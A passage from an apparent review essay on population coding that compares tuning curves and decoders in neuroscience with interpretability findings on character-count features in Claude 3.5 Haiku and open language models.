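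A network can also classify number fairly well with very few number-selective units. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested three networks on 16,000 images of everyday objects. The network trained to recognise objects had 147 number-selective units (0.39%), most of them tuned to 1. The one trained to report number had only 19 (0.05%), tuned to 28 or 30, yet it classified number fairly well, even for objects it had never seen. Brandes and colleagues suggest that this network spreads number over the whole population. However, their sample was even larger than Zhang and Wu's, so the selection rule was also at its strictest and would have excluded units with real but imperfect tuning to number. Under either explanation, the number of tuned units is a poor guide to what a network can do, though an untrained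 or shuffled copy of the network at least gives a baseline for the count.

### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The case that most resembles a bank of neurons comes from a language model. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of fixed width, so predicting it well requires predicting where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One of their examples is wrapped at 50 characters, and its last line begins with the 42 characters "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would overrun the limit, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

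The model receives text as a list of integers, one per token, with no lengths attached, so it has to calculate whether a line is nearly full, which a person can see. It has to add up the characters since the last line break, work out the allowed width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet produced. Gurnee and colleagues call the number of characters since the last line break the line character count.

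To measure tuning to the number of characters since the last line break, the researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters. They used 28 values of k, from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to all of them, and by the third line it placed line breaks correctly with high probability. Varying the width separates a token's distance from the start of its line from its distance to the end. A token 40 characters into its line is at the end when k is 40 but has about 110 characters left when k is 150.

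Gurnee and colleagues began with two features that were active on the word "called" in the aluminium example. One seemed to respond to character counts of about 35 to 55, the other to about 45 to 65. Both came from a dictionary of 10 million features that the researchers had learned with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. To find the rest of the family, they grouped tokens by character count and averaged each feature's activation within each group, which gave each feature a tuning curve. They then looked for features whose curves were smooth and varied strongly with the count, and found ten.

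For most counts, two of the ten features are active, and sometimes three. As the count rises, one feature's activation falls while its neighbour's rises. Features for positions far along the line respond to a wider range of counts than features near its start. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the widening of number tuning in animals. Their comparison is qualitative, and they don't establish whether the ten curves would be equally wide on a logarithmic axis, as those of the image network's number units nearly were.

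Gurnee and colleagues also described the same activity without reference to features. They averaged the residual stream after the second layer over all tokens with a given count, which gave one mean vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these vectors. In the space they span, the vectors form a single rippled curve, something like a helix. The researchers then rebuilt the residual stream from the ten features alone, averaged it in the same way, and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks close to each feature's direction. Ten tuning curves are therefore enough to locate 150 counts, because the mixture of two or three neighbouring features shifts gradually from one count to the next.

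The 95% refers to averages. Individual tokens scatter around the curve, and classifiers trained to read off the count typically miss by about five characters. The tuning curves also average over line width and distance from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to the same range of counts, roughly 20 to 45. One responds at every line width, another mostly in wide text, and the third mostly when the end of the line is near, so a plot against character count alone makes them look like duplicates. However, dictionaries of different sizes produced families with very similar curves, which is more stability than the toy simulations of Michaud and colleagues would suggest.

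Haiku has other families of this kind. Features on the line-break tokens respond to ranges of line width, and others to ranges of characters remaining. Some respond to how much room was left when the previous line broke, and others to the row or column of a table in Markdown, a plain-text format. Features for the length of a single token are coarser, distinguishing only short, medium and long tokens, and some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues say that they could not identify most of these roles from the passages that activate each feature. Dozens of features all seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by using synthetic text with known counts and widths. In addition to the tuning evidence, patching experiments that replaced the mean activity for one count with that for another show that the six-dimensional subspace affects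 where Haiku breaks the line.

### The same search in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the measurements on models whose weights, unlike Haiku's, are public, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the newer models predicted line breaks well. The Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the breaks correctly, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters predicted 61% to 68%. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. Size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 and reached 64%. T-Tech attributes it mainly to how much wrapped text was in each model's training data.

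T-Tech took the features from autoencoders that other groups had published. It averaged each feature's activation at every position and ranked the features by how much this average varied across positions. Many of the top features had hill-shaped curves. For example, one in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near the 62nd character, and one in Gemma-2-9B near the 69th. Among the top 20 in each model, the peaks covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. When T-Tech projected the mean activity of Llama or Gemma-2 onto the span of the selected features, the result nearly matched the original curve. Automatically generated labels for the features often missed their link to position, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found by reading examples.

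Three principal components accounted for 97% of the variance among the means in Llama, whereas it took six to reach 95% in Haiku. The signal was also clearest somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, usually between the third and sixth layers, although in two models it was clearest much later.

Using a single line width creates an ambiguity that the Haiku study avoided. If every line is about 150 characters long, a token 140 characters in always has about ten left, so a feature that peaks at 140 could be tuned to either quantity. Some of the "position" features in the open models may therefore be detectors for the approaching end of the line. Repeating the measurement at a width of 80 would distinguish the two, since a feature for characters remaining would now peak at 70, while no line would be long enough to reach the preferred count of a feature for character count.

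GPT-2 is a rough counterpart to the untrained networks in the number studies. It does the task badly, but it also has features whose activation varies with position. Their curves are less clean and bunch towards the ends of the line. GPT-2 therefore has some position tuning but makes little use of it.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether Haiku's arrangement is general. They studied four kinds of ordered variable in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: a token's depth in nested brackets, the indentation level of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number in ordinary text. They averaged the residual stream for each value of a variable, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, then counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance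 among the means. They also trained linear probes, which are classifiers or regressions that predict the value from the activations.

For the two Gemma models, they ranked features from published autoencoders by how much their average activation varied between values, and kept the top 20. They counted a feature as selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and as monotonic if its tuning curve rose throughout or fell throughout, at least roughly. No autoencoder was available for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the best probe scores on test data for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, in that order, and the feature counts for the two Gemma models, with 2B first.

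| Variable | Values | Best probe score on test data | Components for 90% | Selective features, of 20 | Monotonic features, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.57 | 1 | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 0.98 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 2–3 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 0.75 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 1–4 | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
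| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.69 (R²) | 4–5 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

Each score is the share of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives R², the share of variance the probe predicts. The component counts are for the middle and later layers.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column form one-dimensional manifolds tiled by features that resemble place cells, because a model can compute both from the identity of the current token. In their account, variables that require information from elsewhere in the text have more complicated shapes, and order of magnitude has no orderly family of features.

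Bracket depth is the main example in this account, but it is weak evidence. In the reported comparison, the mean vectors for depths 2 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B have nearly identical directions, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. One distant point is enough to produce a single dominant principal component. If ten of the eleven means lie at distance r from a common centre, in unrelated directions and no particular order, while the mean for depth 0 lies 10r away, the first component holds about 91% of the variance. That component separates depth 0 from the rest but doesn't show whether depth 3 comes between 2 and 4. Nearly identical directions could still hide small, well-ordered differences, so this doesn't prove that the order is missing. Repeating the analysis without depth 0 would settle whether the other ten depths are ordered.

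The probes provide little reassurance, since they were right on at least 99% of the tokens they were trained on but only 53% to 57% of new ones. Bassi and Tomar compare the test score with a chance level of 9%, or one in eleven, but a probe could beat that by always predicting the most common depth if some depths are more common than others. They suspect that the probes learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth. That suspicion also undermines the explanation. An opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 7, so a model can determine the depth only by keeping track of every bracket opened and closed so far. Identifying a table column similarly requires counting separators. Bassi and Tomar found that the bracket means are already organised at the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on its own token, so that organisation can't reflect a count.

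A single dominant component is also the wrong sign to look for. If one direction holds over 90% of the variance, the means lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's character counts lie on a curve that bends through six dimensions. Both have an intrinsic dimension of one, but only the curve leaves room for features with a peak in the middle. Write the points on a straight line as x(t) = x₀ + t·v, where t is the position along it. A feature with encoder w and threshold b then has the activation

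max(0, w·x(t) − b) = max(0, (w·x₀ − b) + t·(w·v))

which can only rise with t or only fall. (This is exact for points on the line and approximate for real tokens, which scatter around it.) Such features can mark the two ends of a line, but they can't tile its interior. The three bracket features that Bassi and Tomar plot as typical fit this pattern. One detects depth 0, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth tested, where, as with the number cells that Roitman and colleagues recorded, a peak and a continuing rise look the same. The detector for depth 0 is not even specific to brackets. It is one of four features that rank in the top 20 for several of the variables, and Bassi and Tomar describe all four as marking the beginning of a structure.

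Bassi and Tomar's counts of monotonic features are also inconclusive. A bell-shaped curve rises and then falls, so a perfectly tiled family has few monotonic members, at most the ones at the ends. Tiling would therefore produce the zeros they report for order of magnitude, although they count those zeros as evidence against it. T-Tech treats the same shape, a hill instead of a slope, as the mark of a position feature. Bassi and Tomar's remark that the curves for order of magnitude are erratic is better evidence against an orderly family, since a curve with several peaks does break the pattern. The label may be part of the problem, because it puts 1,000 and 9,999 in one class. A feature tuned to years would cover a small part of that class and look noisy when averaged over all of it.

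The measure of selectivity is also a problem, because it depends on how many values the variable takes. Take an idealised feature with a response of 1 at its preferred value, 0.5 at each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. Over the 11 bracket depths, its mean is 2/11 and its peak is 5.5 times the mean, so it passes. Over the six indentation levels, its mean is 2/6 and its peak is exactly three times the mean, so it fails. If its preferred value is instead the lowest or highest indentation level, it has only one neighbour and its peak is four times the mean, so it passes. A rule like this would find few selective features for indentation, mostly at the ends of the range. Bassi and Tomar report that indentation features favour the boundary values, which could partly be an effect of the rule.

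Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the top three principal directions matter by replacing a token's activity along them with that of a token that had a different value. The probes' accuracy dropped by 0.26 to 0.42 for brackets, 0.49 to 0.67 for indentation, 0.58 to 0.69 for table rows and 0.65 to 0.83 for table columns. Replacing activity along three random directions changed accuracy by 0.01 or less. Their workshop abstract calls this causal confirmation, but the paper says that the test shows where the information is concentrated and does not test the model's behaviour. A probe is bound to read a different value once the activity along the directions that distinguish the values has been replaced.

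Bassi and Tomar compared models by scoring how far each attention head rearranges the distances between the means. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, against 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and the heads responsible kept the levels in order. For order of magnitude, Qwen3-4B's highest score was nearly as large, but the magnitudes did not stay in order. So two models can read indentation equally well and still process it quite differently. The strong rearrangement appeared in the one model without an autoencoder, so it is not yet known whether it goes with a cleaner family of features.

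Table columns remain the most promising of the five. The probes rarely fail on new tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features for the column index in Haiku. We still lack a set of tuning curves for the Gemma models.

### When to call a family tiled

In these studies, "tiling" has variously meant a set of hill-shaped curves, a high peak relative to the mean, or just a small number of principal components. Four requirements would make the term more precise.

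1. Coverage: at every value in the tested range, at least one member responds clearly above its background level. The largest gap should be reported along with the number of members.
2. Overlap: at most values two or more members are active together, while each member is silent over much of the range.
3. Order: each member has one main peak, the peaks fall at different values, including values away from the ends, and members with nearby peaks respond more alike than members with distant ones.
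4. Held-out inputs: the tuning curves keep their peaks and widths on inputs that played no part in choosing the members, including inputs where the usual companions of the variable change.

Features have to overlap on single inputs as well as on average. If one feature switches off and the next switches on at a count that varies between 38 and 48 from text to text, their average curves will cross smoothly even though the features are never active together. The features in Haiku's family do seem to overlap on single inputs, because Gurnee and colleagues often saw several counting features active at different strengths on one token.

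Order is the easiest property to get from noise, because any collection of noisy curves forms a neat diagonal band when sorted by peak position. Sorting the features using half of the inputs and plotting their responses to the other half avoids this, since only real tuning will stay on the diagonal. False positives are a bigger problem with a large dictionary, since a test that passes 1% of untuned features would admit up to 100,000 from a dictionary of 10 million. Repeating the whole search with the values randomly assigned to the inputs also helps, because it shows how many orderly features appear by chance.

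The studies differ most on the last requirement, that the family hold on new inputs. Haiku's family persisted across 28 line widths and several dictionaries, and two of its members first appeared on a passage outside the synthetic set. The open-model families have coverage and hill-shaped curves but were measured at only one line width. The number units of Nasr and colleagues had coverage, overlap and order on 336 images, but no longer qualified as number units when Zhang and Wu added more images. For bracket depth, the plotted features leave the interior of the range empty, so the family already fails the order requirement.

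## Decoding studies: recovering a value from many overlapping responses

A decoder uses tuning curves in reverse, estimating a value from one set of responses to it. Its errors measure how precisely the whole population determines the value on a single occasion, when every response differs somewhat from its average. Neatly tiled averaged curves can't show this, whether they come from neurons or features.

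### Five decoders and one set of counts

Suppose four units prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with mean spike counts of

f_i(θ) = 10 + 10 cos(θ − θ_i)

At a true angle of 30°, the units' mean spike counts are 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. On one trial, they fire 20, 13, 1 and 6 spikes.

The crudest decoder reports the preferred value of the most active unit, which is 0° in this example. It needs only the units' preferred values, but it has just four possible answers, so it can be off by 45° even without noise. In a denser bank, the units near the peak have almost equal mean responses, so noise determines which of them fires most.

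The population vector uses every unit. Each one contributes an arrow along its preferred direction u_i, with a length equal to its count r_i minus a baseline b_i, and the estimate is the direction of the sum:

V = Σ (r_i − b_i) u_i

With a baseline of 10, the four lengths are 10, 3, −9 and −4. A negative length reverses the arrow, so V = (10 + 9, 3 + 4) = (19, 7), which points to about 20°. This decoder requires the baselines as well as the preferred directions, and it is biased when the preferred directions are unevenly spread. If a second unit preferring 0° were added to the bank, the population vector would point to 21° for a true angle of 30°, even if every unit fired exactly its mean count.

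The optimal linear estimator corrects for such crowding. It is also a weighted sum, but the weights come from a sample of responses to known angles:

û = W(r − r̄),  W = C_ur C_rr⁻¹

Here û is the estimated direction as a pair of coordinates, and r̄ contains the average responses. C_rr is the covariance of the responses with one another over the whole sample, and C_ur is their covariance with the true direction. These weights give the smallest mean squared error of any linear decoder. For the symmetrical four-unit bank, they reproduce the population vector's 20°. For the crowded five-unit bank, they bring the noise-free estimate from 21° back to 29°. The remaining bias comes from the restriction to weighted sums and from shrinkage, since minimising squared error pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

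Maximum likelihood asks which angle would make the observed counts most probable. For independent Poisson counts, the probability is

P(r | θ) = Π e^(−f_i(θ)) f_i(θ)^(r_i) / r_i!

In this bank the four means add up to 40 at every angle, so the only part of the log likelihood that varies with θ is Σ r_i ln f_i(θ), which peaks at about 23.5°. The crudest decoder's answer, 0°, has zero likelihood because the 180° unit has a mean of zero there, yet it fired once. Without that spike, the maximum likelihood estimate would fall to 14°, while the population vector would move by only 1°. Maximum likelihood gives so much weight to one spike because Poisson noise is small where the mean is small. It therefore requires the full tuning curves and the correct noise distribution. It is unbiased with many neurons and the right model, but neither condition is guaranteed in practice.

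Bayesian decoding multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability of each angle before anyone looks at the responses:

P(θ | r) ∝ P(r | θ) P(θ)

With a flat prior, the peak stays at 23.5°. A prior proportional to exp(2 cos(θ − 90°)), which makes 90° about 55 times as probable as 270°, moves it to 26°. The mirror-image prior, centred on 270°, moves it to 21°. This decoder is biased towards common values by design, which makes it more accurate on average but less accurate on rare values. The prior's influence fades as the counting time grows, because more spikes sharpen the likelihood while the prior stays the same. The user must also choose a loss function, the cost of each kind of error, which determines whether to report the peak of the distribution, its mean or something else.

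One trial isn't enough to rank the decoders. Over many trials at 30°, the population vector's estimates would have a standard deviation of about 13°, while the bank's Fisher information limits an unbiased decoder to 9° at best. The gap can be much smaller. When Pouget and colleagues compared decoders on the cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons, all of them came within a few degrees of the wind direction. The Bayesian decoder was best on average, but the population vector was the most accurate for some directions. They add that probabilistic decoders usually have a larger advantage in dense banks of narrow curves.

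### Reaching, running and counting

In experiments published in 1986, the population vector gave good estimates of the direction of arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Rhesus monkeys pushed a central button and then whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up, each 12.5 cm from the centre in a different direction in three-dimensional space. Of 282 neurons in the arm area, 224 (79%) had responses that fitted a cosine curve around a preferred direction. These curves are so broad that one neuron's response gives little information about where the arm will go, but the population vector missed the direction of movement by only 15.8° on average. With 12 neurons drawn at random from the 224, the average error was 29.7°. It was almost the same in a second monkey with 12 suitable neurons.

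Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, point out that experimenters usually recorded such neurons one after another and then combined the recordings as though the neurons had fired together. These data can't reveal noise that several neurons share on the same trial. Experimenters could avoid this problem with place cells, because bundles of fine wires could record dozens of them at once.

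In a 1993 experiment, each of three rats foraged for chocolate pellets while electrodes recorded between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons. A template-matching decoder compared the firing rates over one second with the average rates at every location and chose the closest match. After the experimenters subtracted about 5 cm for inaccuracy in tracking the animal, the error was roughly 5 cm in two rats and 2 cm in the third, which had the most recorded cells. They estimated that an error of 1 cm would take about 130 cells with a full second of firing, or 380 with a tenth of a second. These errors are probably somewhat optimistic, since the average rates came from the same minutes of recording used to test the decoder. When the rats then entered an unfamiliar half of the box, the errors were larger at first and shrank as the place fields settled.

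Zhang and colleagues estimated the firing-rate maps of 25 place cells from seven minutes of data as a rat ran around a figure-of-eight track, then decoded its position from the next seven minutes. They also showed that the population vector, template matching and the optimal linear estimator differ only in the template φ_i(x) they assign to each cell over positions x. In all three, the decoder computes the sum Σ n_i φ_i(x) from the spike counts n_i and picks the position where it is highest. The simplest template is the cell's own firing-rate map, which often produced a broad distribution with several peaks.

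The Bayesian decoder usually gave a single sharp peak. For Poisson cells counted over a time τ, it computes

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × Π f_i(x)^(n_i) × exp(−τ Σ f_i(x))

where f_i(x) is the firing-rate map of cell i and P(x) is the share of its time that the rat spent at x. On a narrow track this prior does a lot of work, because it excludes every position off the track. Accuracy improved further when Zhang and colleagues added a continuity constraint, which uses two successive time steps to discourage impossible leaps. The best errors were within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum. Even so, the decoded path tended to jump about when the rat stopped running. The decoder may have failed at those moments, or the cells may have been active for some reason other than the rat's current position. A decoder that can only return positions will turn either kind of activity into a position.

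In number decoding, a single accuracy figure can obscure large differences between numbers. Number cells in the monkey's ventral intraparietal area also respond when the animal plans how many hand movements to make. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports that a classifier trained on 246 neurons from this area identified the planned number, from one to five, on 66.5% of new trials, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right 99.6% of the time for one movement, 86.3% for two, 55.9% for three, 41.3% for four and 49.3% for five. Most errors were adjacent numbers, as expected from overlapping tuning curves. The slightly higher accuracy for five than for four may be an edge effect, since the classifier could confuse five with only one adjacent number.

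### Precise neurons in an imprecise mouse

The largest recordings have shown the widest gap between how precisely a decoder can distinguish stimuli and how precisely the animal does. Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021) describes how Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues showed mice striped images at random orientations while recording up to 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Single neurons responded very differently from one presentation to the next. By pooling the responses, the researchers could distinguish orientations 0.3° apart, a difference about a hundred times smaller than mice appear to detect in behavioural tests.

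Pachitariu and Stringer conclude that later processing limits the animal's performance. That is plausible, but part of the gap between decoder and mouse comes from the comparison itself. The decoder was trained on labelled examples of the exact stimuli for a single task, whereas a mouse has to work out what the task is, stay motivated and learn from far fewer trials. The recorded mice only watched the images and were not attempting a discrimination.

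There is also no reason to expect a brain to contain such a decoder. Pouget and colleagues argue that neurons almost never need to recover the stimulus as an explicit number, and instead use one population code to compute another. Some tasks require much less than full decoding. A weighted sum of the responses is enough to judge whether an edge is tilted slightly clockwise or anticlockwise of 45°. Under Poisson noise, the best weight for each neuron is the slope of its tuning curve at 45° divided by its mean response there. A neuron that prefers exactly 45° gets a weight of zero, because its curve is flat there. Decoding accuracy is therefore best treated as a measure of the information available to later stages, which may differ from the information they use.

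### Noise that more neurons can't average away

If each neuron's noise were independent, the variance of the best estimate would fall in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, and a large enough population could estimate the value to any desired precision. But real neurons share some of their variability across repeated trials of the same stimulus, and these shared fluctuations are called noise correlations.

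Some noise shared across units does little harm to a suitable decoder. Suppose that all four units in the worked example fire five extra spikes on the same trial, giving counts of 25, 18, 6 and 11. The extra arrows cancel, and the population vector still points to 20°. The Poisson maximum likelihood estimate rises from 23.5° to almost 35°, because under its noise model six spikes from the 180° unit are strong evidence against angles near 0°. A more sophisticated decoder can therefore do worse than a simpler one when its noise model is wrong.

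The correlations that no decoder can remove are those that imitate a change in the stimulus. If the signal arriving from the eye jitters by 1°, every neuron in the cortex responds as though the edge had turned by 1°. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains why this is likely to happen: cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal. Theoretical work from 2014 named such fluctuations differential correlations. They add a term to the noise covariance,

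Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

where f′ is the vector of the tuning curves' slopes at the current stimulus, ε is the variance of the jitter, and Σ₀ is the rest of the noise. If Σ₀ alone would allow a variance of v/N with N neurons, the best linear decoder now has a variance of v/N + ε. With v = 100 square degrees and ε = 1, the standard deviation is 1.41° for 100 neurons, 1.05° for 1,000 and 1.005° for 10,000. It never falls below 1°.

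Experimenters more often measure limited-range correlations, which are strongest between neurons with similar preferred values. These are harmful in a bank of identical, evenly spaced curves, because rotating the stimulus slightly changes the responses in a smooth pattern across the bank, and the shared noise is smooth too. Simulations published in 2011 gave the neurons different peak rates instead. The same rotation then changed the responses in a jagged pattern, which smooth noise could not reproduce, and the information in the mean responses kept growing with population size. Beyond a few hundred neurons, stronger correlations improved the code. Much of this improvement came from a drop in total noise, which occurs when correlations rise while each neuron's variance stays fixed. When the simulations held total noise constant, the strength of the correlations hardly mattered in large populations,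 but the diversity of the curves still did. Diversity does not protect against jitter in the input, because jitter shifts the responses along f′, the vector of the curves' slopes, whatever shapes the curves have.

Researchers still disagree about whether the mouse's visual cortex reaches such a ceiling. Differential correlations are probably small and masked by larger, harmless ones, so researchers look for them indirectly, by measuring how information grows as they include more neurons. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* applied this approach to hundreds of simultaneously recorded neurons and found signs of a limit. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion using recordings that Stringer's group made of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice.

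Moosavi and colleagues split the noise into components and measured how closely each one aligned with the change in response that the stimulus causes. The largest components aligned with it, which makes the code redundant. But enough of the change fell along components with little noise for information to keep rising as neurons were added. In one mouse, they project that information grows as N^0.52, where N is the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons would give about 3.3 times the information and cut the standard deviation of an estimate by a factor of 1.8. They also simulated populations whose information has no ceiling and found that an analysis restricted to a few dimensions, like one used in earlier work, wrongly indicated a ceiling.

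Moosavi and colleagues' criticism of the earlier evidence is stronger than their own claim that information is unbounded. A curve that levels off can fit a limited range of data even if information keeps growing with population size. But their power law can't rule out a ceiling in larger populations, because it was also fitted to a limited range. They acknowledge that the cortex can't contain more information about the image than the retina supplies. Both sides agree that, in the populations recorded so far, each additional neuron contributes less than it would if its noise were independent of the other neurons' noise.

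### Reading the character count in Haiku

The obvious first decoder for Haiku's character count is a linear probe, the counterpart of the optimal linear estimator. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the residual stream after layer 1 and obtained an R² of 0.985. The fit is this good even though the count follows a curve through six dimensions, as the previous section described, rather than a straight line.

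A half-circle shows how both can be true. If the points (cos t, sin t) are spaced evenly from t = 0° to t = 180°, a linear regression that predicts t from the two coordinates has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, even though the points bend through half a turn. There is no noise, so the remaining errors are systematic. If the half-circle stood for counts from 1 to 150, the probe would predict values about 14 characters too high for the lowest counts and about 14 too low for the highest. Haiku's curve has a different shape, so these figures don't apply to it, but any report of a linear probe's average error should still include a plot of its error at each count.

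Gurnee and colleagues also trained a logistic probe with 150 possible answers, one for each count. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each count c, adds a constant, and converts the 150 scores into probabilities. This is closely related to the Bayesian decoder. The logarithm of the Poisson version is

ln P(c | r) = Σ r_i ln f_i(c) − Σ f_i(c) + ln P(c) + constant

which is also a weighted sum of the responses plus a constant for each count. The difference is that the logistic probe learns its weights from examples and doesn't have to derive them from Poisson noise. It also absorbs a prior from its training text, so it will lean towards whichever counts are common there.

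The five-character error reported earlier for the logistic probes is a root mean squared error, and the linear probe may be about as precise. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to an error of 5.3 characters. So accuracy alone can't show whether the model represents the count along a line or a curve. It also can't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones, since a probe that is exactly right on 99% of tokens and off by 50 characters on the rest would also have a root mean squared error of 5. Large errors are worth checking for in Haiku, because the average response of the probe for a given count falls with distance from that count, then partly recovers at counts further away. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and trace it to packing a strongly curved path into few dimensions.

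Simpler decoders can run on the ten character-count features alone. Reporting the preferred count of the most active feature gives only ten possible answers for 150 counts. For a variable with two ends, the counterpart of the population vector is a weighted average of preferred values, Σ z_i c_i / Σ z_i, where z_i is a feature's activation and c_i is its preferred count. In the aluminium example, the two features active on "called" seemed to cover counts of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. If their preferred counts are near the midpoints, 45 and 55, every weighted average of the two is at least 45, but the true count is 42. Matching the activations against the measured tuning curves avoids this bias. Gurnee and colleagues describe a geometric version of this matching, in which the estimate is the nearest point on the curve and the length of the activity vector indicates confidence.

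### What replaces Poisson noise

Poisson noise is the wrong model for features. Their activations aren't whole numbers, and whether the variance equals the mean, as Poisson noise requires, depends on the choice of units. Doubling a feature's activations doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, and the scale of a feature is a matter of convention (Gurnee and colleagues divide each one by its maximum). Many activations are also exactly zero, so the decoder needs a separate estimate of how often each feature is zero at each count.

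The scatter also comes from differences between texts, not from randomness in the units, and some of it is structured. Haiku's three features for counts of roughly 20 to 45 respond at different line widths and distances from the line's end, so their activations at a fixed count can't be independent. A decoder that assumes independence would treat them as three separate pieces of evidence.

The remedy is to collect many texts at each count and measure the mean, the covariance and the share of zeros. The texts should vary in width, content and formatting, since the result applies only to the mix of texts sampled. The test set should consist of whole documents that the decoder has never seen, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. To find out how much the correlations matter, one can shuffle each feature's activations separately among tokens with the same count, which preserves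 every tuning curve but destroys the correlations. If a decoder trained and tested on the shuffled data is much more accurate, the original features shared errors.

Such repetition could come from the model's own miscounting. If the model overcounts a line by three characters, every count feature shifts as though the line were three characters longer, which is equivalent to differential correlations. Adding features can't correct this, because even a hundred features computed from the same residual stream can't contain more information about the count than the stream does. Some of the five-character error may therefore come from Haiku and some from the probe. The model's line breaks offer a way to separate the two. If the model shares the probe's error, it should tend to break lines too early on tokens where the probe reads too high, when the true count, line width and next word are held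 fixed. If its line breaks are unrelated to the probe's mistakes, the model has better information than the probe extracts.

Like the brain areas that Pouget and colleagues describe, Haiku has no evident need to convert the count into a single number. Some attention heads compare the representation of the count directly with the representation of the line width. One of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in a single tuned neuron, and other heads with different offsets resolve it. A researcher may choose to decode a quantity that the model does not represent cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they started with probes and patching, before looking at the features. They later realized that they had been training probes for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of the token's position and the line width.

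## Efficient-coding theory and its tests in brains and language models

A population need not be equally precise about every value. For example, number-tuned cells in monkeys have wider curves at larger preferred numbers, so they distinguish 3 from 4 more easily than 23 from 24. The efficient-coding hypothesis, which Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed in the 1950s and early 1960s, offers an explanation. Maintaining neurons and firing spikes takes energy, so evolution should favour sensory systems that use limited numbers of both to carry as much information as possible about the inputs that occur. *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2014) uses this idea to derive where a population's tuning curves should lie, how wide they should be and how strongly the neurons should respond.

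### Precision at a single value

When the stimulus s changes by a small amount δ, the mean count of neuron i changes by f_i′(s)δ, where f_i′ is the slope of its tuning curve. A Poisson count with mean f_i has a standard deviation of √f_i. The squared change, measured against the noise, is therefore f_i′²δ²/f_i, and the contributions of independent neurons add up. Leaving out δ² gives the population's Fisher information:

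J(s) = Σ f_i′(s)² / f_i(s)

No unbiased decoder can have a variance below 1/J(s). For the four-unit bank in the previous section, J(s) is 40 at every angle, so the standard deviation of an unbiased decoder is at least 1/√40 radians, or about 9°.

J(s) describes one value at a time. To score the whole bank, Ganguli and Simoncelli use mutual information, the average amount by which the responses reduce uncertainty about the stimulus. Calculating it exactly means summing over every possible combination of spike counts, so they maximise a lower bound instead:

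information ≥ H(s) + ½ ∫ p(s) ln( J(s) / 2πe ) ds

Here p(s) is the prior and H(s) is its entropy, which doesn't depend on the neurons. *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* (1998) linked the two kinds of information in this way for large populations. The bound is close when there are many neurons or many spikes. Maximising the bound means maximising the average of log J(s) weighted by p(s), so common values of s count for more.

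### One template, stretched to fit the prior

Searching over every possible set of N curves is intractable, so Ganguli and Simoncelli restrict the search. They start with identical curves spaced one unit apart, which overlap enough that their sum is nearly constant, and then stretch or squeeze the axis underneath them:

f_i(s) = g(s_i) h(D(s) − i)

The function h is the template. D(s) is the running total of a density d(s), the number of curves per unit of s, and the preferred value s_i is the point where D reaches i. The gain g sets the height of the curves. Where the density doubles, the curves are half as far apart and half as wide, so each value still activates about the same number of them. Their slopes double, so the squared slopes quadruple. Doubling the gain doubles both the slopes and the rates, which doubles the ratio of squared slope to rate. The result is

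J(s) ≈ c d(s)² g(s)

where the constant c depends only on the template.

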